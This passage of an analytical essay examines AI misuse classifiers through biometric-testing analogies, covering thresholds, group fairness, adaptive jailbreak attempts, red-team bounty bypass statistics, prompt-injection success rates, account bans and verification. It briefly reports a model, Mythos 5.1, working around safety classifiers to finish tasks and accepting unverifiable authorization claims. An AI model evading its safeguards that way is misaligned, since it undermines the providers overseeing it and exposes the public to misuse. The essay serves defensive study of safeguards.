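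Anthropic could reply that defenders can use other models too. If Kimi K2.7 finds the same flaws, a defender who can't use Fable 5 for the job hasn't lost much either. This reply works well for an individual researcher, but less well for a bank or hospital whose staff can use only approved software, because attackers have no such restriction.

The case is therefore strongest for low-risk and benign work, where attackers have many alternatives, and much weaker for tasks that only the best models can do. Anthropic's policy is similar: it aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find and to allow much of the rest. The disagreement is mostly about how much of that permitted work the margin should block. Moussouris herself wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to hinder defenders. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often the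 margin stops an attack and how often it delays a repair, and Anthropic has published neither figure.

### One threshold or several?

A provider can set different thresholds for different topics. The decision rule supports this because helping with a pathogen can do more harm than helping with a scam. Under topic thresholds, everyone who asks the same question gets the same treatment, so nobody gains by pretending to be someone else. But the burden falls mainly on people who work on the strictest topics, and users have a reason to disguise the subject of a request.

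Thresholds for groups of people are more controversial. NIST's tests found large differences in false positives between demographic groups at a single threshold, and NPL's figures show what separate thresholds could do about them:

| Threshold | FPIR (white / Asian / Black) | True matches found (white / Asian / Black) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 0.04% / 4.0% / 5.5% | 98.7% / 99.4% / 99.2% |
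| 0.85 for everyone | 0.0% / 0.2% / 0.6% | 96.9% / 99.2% / 96.8% |
| 0.80 for white people, 0.85 for others | 0.04% / 0.2% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 99.2% / 96.8% |

The separate thresholds in the last row nearly eliminate the gap in false positives and yield more true matches among white people than a threshold of 0.85 for everyone. The stricter threshold barely raises the miss rate for Asian people, but it raises the rate for Black people from 0.8% to 3.2%. Moving one threshold can equalize false positives or missed matches, but usually not both.

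The groups are also too broad. Black women account for nearly all the false positives among Black people at a threshold of 0.80, so the stricter threshold prevents few false positives among Black men, but it lowers the share of their true matches that the software finds from 98.9% to 95.3%. Separate thresholds for men and women would help, but they would rely on even smaller test samples.

Setting a separate threshold for each ethnic group also has practical problems. Police often search for someone they can't identify, so an officer would have to guess the person's ethnicity from a grainy image. The system could instead use the ethnicity recorded with each custody photo, but people report that themselves, and someone who expected to be searched for could name the group with the strictest threshold. Many people would also object to the police applying different standards by race, even to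 correct a bias.

If a misuse classifier wrongly flagged harmless requests in Swahili more often than in English, a higher threshold for Swahili could make the two rates equal. But if that threshold also missed more misuse, attackers could translate their requests into Swahili. Retraining the classifier on better Swahili examples would take longer, but it would reduce the errors without creating this loophole.

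A provider could also set a lower threshold for a group because misuse is more common in it. The decision rule seems to support this, since a higher prevalence raises the probability that a request from the group is misuse. But the lower threshold also flags more of the group's harmless members. In the bell-curve model, if misuse is ten times as common in one group and the FPR is 0.05% for everyone else, harmless people in that group have an FPR of 0.23%, so they are flagged nearly five times as often because of what other people do. A provider that cares about fairness has reason to give up some accuracy to avoid this.

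A rule that applies only to certain groups also requires a way to check who belongs to them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the order was lifted. If it had only asked users for their nationality, anyone willing to lie could have kept access.

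Verified status has the advantage that people can take steps to obtain it, and it is relevant to the decision. As Anthropic points out, legitimate penetration testing differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorization, which may not be clear from the request. Stating a profession in the request is much weaker evidence than verification. If attackers claim to be penetration testers as often as real testers do, the claim doesn't help the classifier distinguish between them.

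Verification can greatly reduce false flags for honest users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cybersecurity requests from unverified users is misuse, compared with 1 in 100,000 from verified users, and the provider uses a fallback whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 in 10,000. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold for each group gives an FPR of 2.1% for unverified users and 0.15% for verified users. An honest defender who gets verified is therefore falsely flagged about one-fourteenth as often.

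An attacker with a verified account benefits too, because the classifier would miss 2.1% of the attacker's requests instead of 0.15%. This makes verified accounts worth stealing or obtaining with false documents. If enough attackers succeed, misuse is no longer rarer among verified users, and the provider loses its reason for treating them differently. The provider can reduce this risk by checking applicants more carefully and by keeping the strict threshold for requests that few verified users need to make, such as writing ransomware.

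## What happens to the error rates when attackers adapt?

In the bell-curve model, the scores of misuse requests don't depend on where the provider sets the threshold. This assumption fails when attackers change their requests after a block. A classifier's recall may be much lower on an attacker's tenth attempt than on the first.

### Zero-effort and deliberate impostors

Biometric testers distinguish between people who match someone else by chance and people who do so deliberately. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, call an attempt "zero-effort" if impostors present their own face, finger or signature as if logging in to their own account. In a test of signature recognition, a zero-effort impostor signs his own name, which shows almost nothing about how well the system would detect forgeries. Mansfield and Wayman therefore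 suggest that features easy to imitate may need a second error rate, based on active impostors.

The false match rates that NIST and Daugman measured are zero-effort rates, meaning that nobody was trying to pass as someone else. At a login, a false match lets the wrong person in, so it corresponds to misuse that a classifier misses, not to a false positive.

Error rates with and without deliberate attacks can be very different. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry group's rules for certifying biometric login, products at two of the levels may accept at most 0.01% of zero-effort impostors, who present their own biometrics without trying to imitate the user. For attacks with fakes, such as a copied fingerprint, the limit is 15% at one level and 7% at the other. The tolerated rate is 700 to 1,500 times higher for deliberate impostors. These are maximums, and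 a certified product may do much better. But the FIDO Alliance warns that the zero-effort rate gives no information about how well a product would withstand a dedicated attack.

Resistance to deliberate attacks is also harder to measure, because testers can't draw a representative sample of fakes as they can of people. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for such tests, says that tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint are possible and that error rates for one set can't be assumed to apply to another. Testers therefore rate each kind of fake separately and consider how much effort and expertise a successful attack required. NIST also tests the detection of fakes separately from face matching. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the first such evaluation covered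 82 algorithms and that combining several of them improved the results.

An example in the ISO/IEC standard shows how an average detection rate can mislead. Two systems face ten kinds of fake. The first detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so its overall detection rate is 90%. The second detects 85% of each kind. Once an attacker discovers the tenth kind, the first system detects none of that attacker's fakes, while the second still detects 85%.

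A misuse classifier with 90% recall on a fixed test set could have the same kind of gap. Recall measures how often the classifier catches the misuse examples in the test set, but an adaptive attacker looks for examples the classifier misses. Anthropic concluded from developing its own classifiers that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and that regular testing by human attackers remains essential.

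### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt has a chance q of getting past a classifier, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

The binomial model also applies here, with attempts in place of the people in a gallery. A classifier with 95% recall misses 5% of misuse attempts, so q is 5%.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
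|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

At 95% recall, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Recall per exchange can therefore be high even when every attacker succeeds. For example, it is 99% if 100 attackers each get through on their hundredth attempt. Biometric testers avoid this problem by also counting errors per transaction, which can include several attempts. If a system allows three attempts, Mansfield and Wayman count a false acceptance when any of an impostor's three attempts matches.

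The formula is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from refusals. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise that chance by another 0.1 percentage points. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 37 attempts, compared with 693 for someone who learns nothing.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because some attackers may never succeed at a particular task. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts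 and nearly 100% long before 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

In a coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded, though by the rule of three this is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt. Prompt injection targets the agent's user, so these rates don't apply to misuse classifiers, but they show how far a forecast from a single attempt can be from the measured result.

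### What human attackers found

Anthropic's January 2026 paper has the best published data on persistent attackers. The company offered red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, up to $35,000 for bypassing its classifiers. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a bypass as serious if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model.

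| Design | Queries | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious bypasses per query as the design it replaced, but it had only two, so the difference could easily be due to luck. The two designs had 15 serious bypasses between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries. If both were equally hard to bypass, its expected share would be 3.7 of the 15, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 25% (one-sided p = 0.25).

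Pooling the results gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three newer designs together had eight serious bypasses in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original, the chance of a result that low would be about 4.5%. But Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the two cascades, so the designs weren't all tested under the same conditions. The calculations also assume the bypasses were found independently. If one person turned a single discovery into several bypasses, the evidence is weaker than calculated.

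The number of queries is uncertain too. Anthropic counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude anyone using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more people pass this filter and the query count rises, which can make the bypass rate look lower.

Time is another way to measure the difficulty. The four bypasses of the original design that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them. The exchange classifier had only one such bypass, which took 100 hours. The one serious bypass of the cascade with a probe took 30 hours to find, but that figure excludes the work of everyone who tried and failed. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total.

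### Why login systems limit failed attempts

Login systems can limit repeated attempts so that an attacker's chances of success don't keep adding up. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, require biometric logins to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better against impostors who make no effort to imitate the user. They also recommend that a system accept fewer than 7% of attacks that use fake biometrics. A system that meets both standards may allow 10 failed attempts in a row. It must then impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and turn off biometric login after 100 failures in a row. Without protection against fakes, the limits are five and 50.

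The binomial model shows what these limits achieve:

| Attempts | Zero-effort impostor (1 in 10,000) | Deliberate impostor (7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

The limits keep the risk from chance matches low but would do little to stop a deliberate impostor if each attempt were independent. In practice, a fake that fails once will probably fail again, so the figures in the last column are likely to be too high. Even so, NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user has, partly because the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation.

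For other login methods, NIST's general limit is 100 failed attempts. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST weighed that risk against the trouble of recovering a locked account. Attackers can also lock out an account's owner by failing on purpose. To make this less likely, NIST suggests delays that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account approaches its limit.

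These limits work because they protect one particular account. An impostor trying to get into Alice's account gains nothing by opening another one, but someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model doesn't care which account receives it.

### Bans, delays and identity checks

Banning an account that the attacker can replace mainly makes the attack more expensive. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the provider bans an account after five blocked attempts. Each account then gives the attacker a 4.9% chance of success, and 14 accounts give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Those 14 accounts cost $14 if each costs $1, or $7,000 if each requires a new identity that costs $500.

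Anthropic's red-team results suggest how many accounts real attackers might need. The classifiers refused more than 5% of the counted queries, so the 198,000 attempts on the newest system led to at least 9,900 refusals. If each account had been banned after five refusals, those attempts would have used up about 2,000 accounts and produced one serious bypass. The successful red-teamer alone would have needed far fewer accounts, and real attackers would probably choose their attempts more carefully if each refusal brought them closer to a ban. Banning accounts after a fixed number of flags would also catch many honest heavy users, as the Poisson calculation showed.

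Rate limits slow attackers down instead of taking away their accounts. An hour's delay after each refusal would have added at least 9,900 hours of waiting to the red-teamers' 1,736 hours of work, while a 30-second delay would have added about 80. Attackers with many accounts can wait on all of them at once, so rate limits also depend on accounts being hard to replace. With 500,000 false flags a day, an hour's delay after each would also make honest users wait a total of 500,000 hours a day. A provider could delay users only after several flags, which would spare someone who rewords a question once but not a virologist who gets flagged all day.

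NIST recommends resetting the count of failed login attempts after a successful login, because the login is good evidence that the user is the account's owner. Misuse screening has no equivalent, since anyone can send a harmless request. Repeated attempts to get past a classifier aren't proof of bad intentions by the user either. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use of Mythos 5.1 in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers to finish a user's task.

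Identity checks make it harder to get around bans and rate limits by opening new accounts, because a verified identity is harder to replace than an email address. They also exclude or delay many honest users. The provider has to do the checking outside the conversation, because models can accept claims of authorization that they can't verify. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

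### The June 2026 bypass

When attackers adapt, the provider responds, and its response can also hurt harmless users. For example, Amazon researchers used a method that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, after learning of the method, and Anthropic suspended the model three days after its release.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

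Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, but even a small one would affect many people. If a service handled 200 million harmless coding exchanges a day and the new classifier raised the FPR on them by 0.01 percentage points, users who had nothing to do with the bypass would get 20,000 more false flags a day.

The 99% figure is also a recall rate for one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new one.

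Fixing the June bypass probably had little direct security benefit, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity bypasses, and its first criterion is how far a bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A bypass that scores zero on this criterion is rated informational, however well it works, and the June bypass would probably have scored at or near zero. The fix still mattered to users if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls, because a model with more false positives is more useful than no model.

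The extra false positives don't have to be permanent. In August, Anthropic greatly reduced false positives in biology by retraining its biology classifier, and in September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. But if a provider adds a classifier after each new bypass and never retrains the old ones, the system's FPR will keep rising.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

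Determined attackers may also leave a screened service and run their own copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7, where they can choose whether to use a classifier. Harmless users who stay with the service still face its false positives.

In the earlier example with one billion exchanges a day, the classifier produced 9,500 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones, or about 53 false flags for each correct one. If 90% of the misuse moved to other models, correct flags would drop to 950 while false flags would stay at about 500,000. Precision would fall from 1.9% to 0.19%, with about 526 false flags for each correct one. If the most skilled attackers left first, the classifier's recall might rise, because the remaining misuse would be easier to catch.

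Nobody has published a count of attackers who moved, so the size of this effect is unknown. Low precision wouldn't prove the classifier was useless, because attackers may have left to avoid it. If the provider responded to the lower prevalence by raising the threshold, some of them might come back. The provider should therefore consider how much misuse there would be without the classifier, which it can't observe while the classifier is running.

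Attackers have the most reason to move to another tool when it works just as well. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so the bypass would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A safeguard that was worth its false positives at launch can stop being worth them as other models catch up, even if its error rates never change.

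### The value of cost and delay

A classifier that misses some attackers can still be useful by making attacks take more effort, and biometric testers count this as a kind of strength. NIST's *Strength of function for authenticators* describes a draft method for comparing login systems by their matching accuracy, their detection of fakes and the effort needed to break them.

One drawback for attackers is that bypasses can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested two kinds of bypass on Claude Opus 4, using the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Random guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. If a project needed correct answers to five questions this hard, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 22% to 2.8% or 0.35%. Anthropic warns that the loss varies a lot between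 bypasses, so attackers can probably find ones that reduce accuracy less.

The evidence on how long safeguards delay attackers is more mixed. According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed a few hours to get past Fable 5's launch safeguards on single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, its testers could also get the model to carry out several harmful steps as an agent, but they did not complete a full long task. The institute cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so these times don't measure the safeguards' relative robustness.

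A delay of a few days helps only if the provider notices the attempts and responds in that time. In June, the export controls stayed in place for 18 days, though Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic has since announced a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock.

The first person to find a bypass also does most of the work. Once it is public, others can use it without repeating that work, so Anthropic's severity scale gives published techniques the highest score for discoverability. Automation could reduce the effort needed to find a bypass. Experts outside the bounty program found bypasses of the first cascade that worked across all the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. If AI agents take over more of that work, 1,736 hours of testing by people will be a poor guide to how much effort the same search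 takes an attacker.
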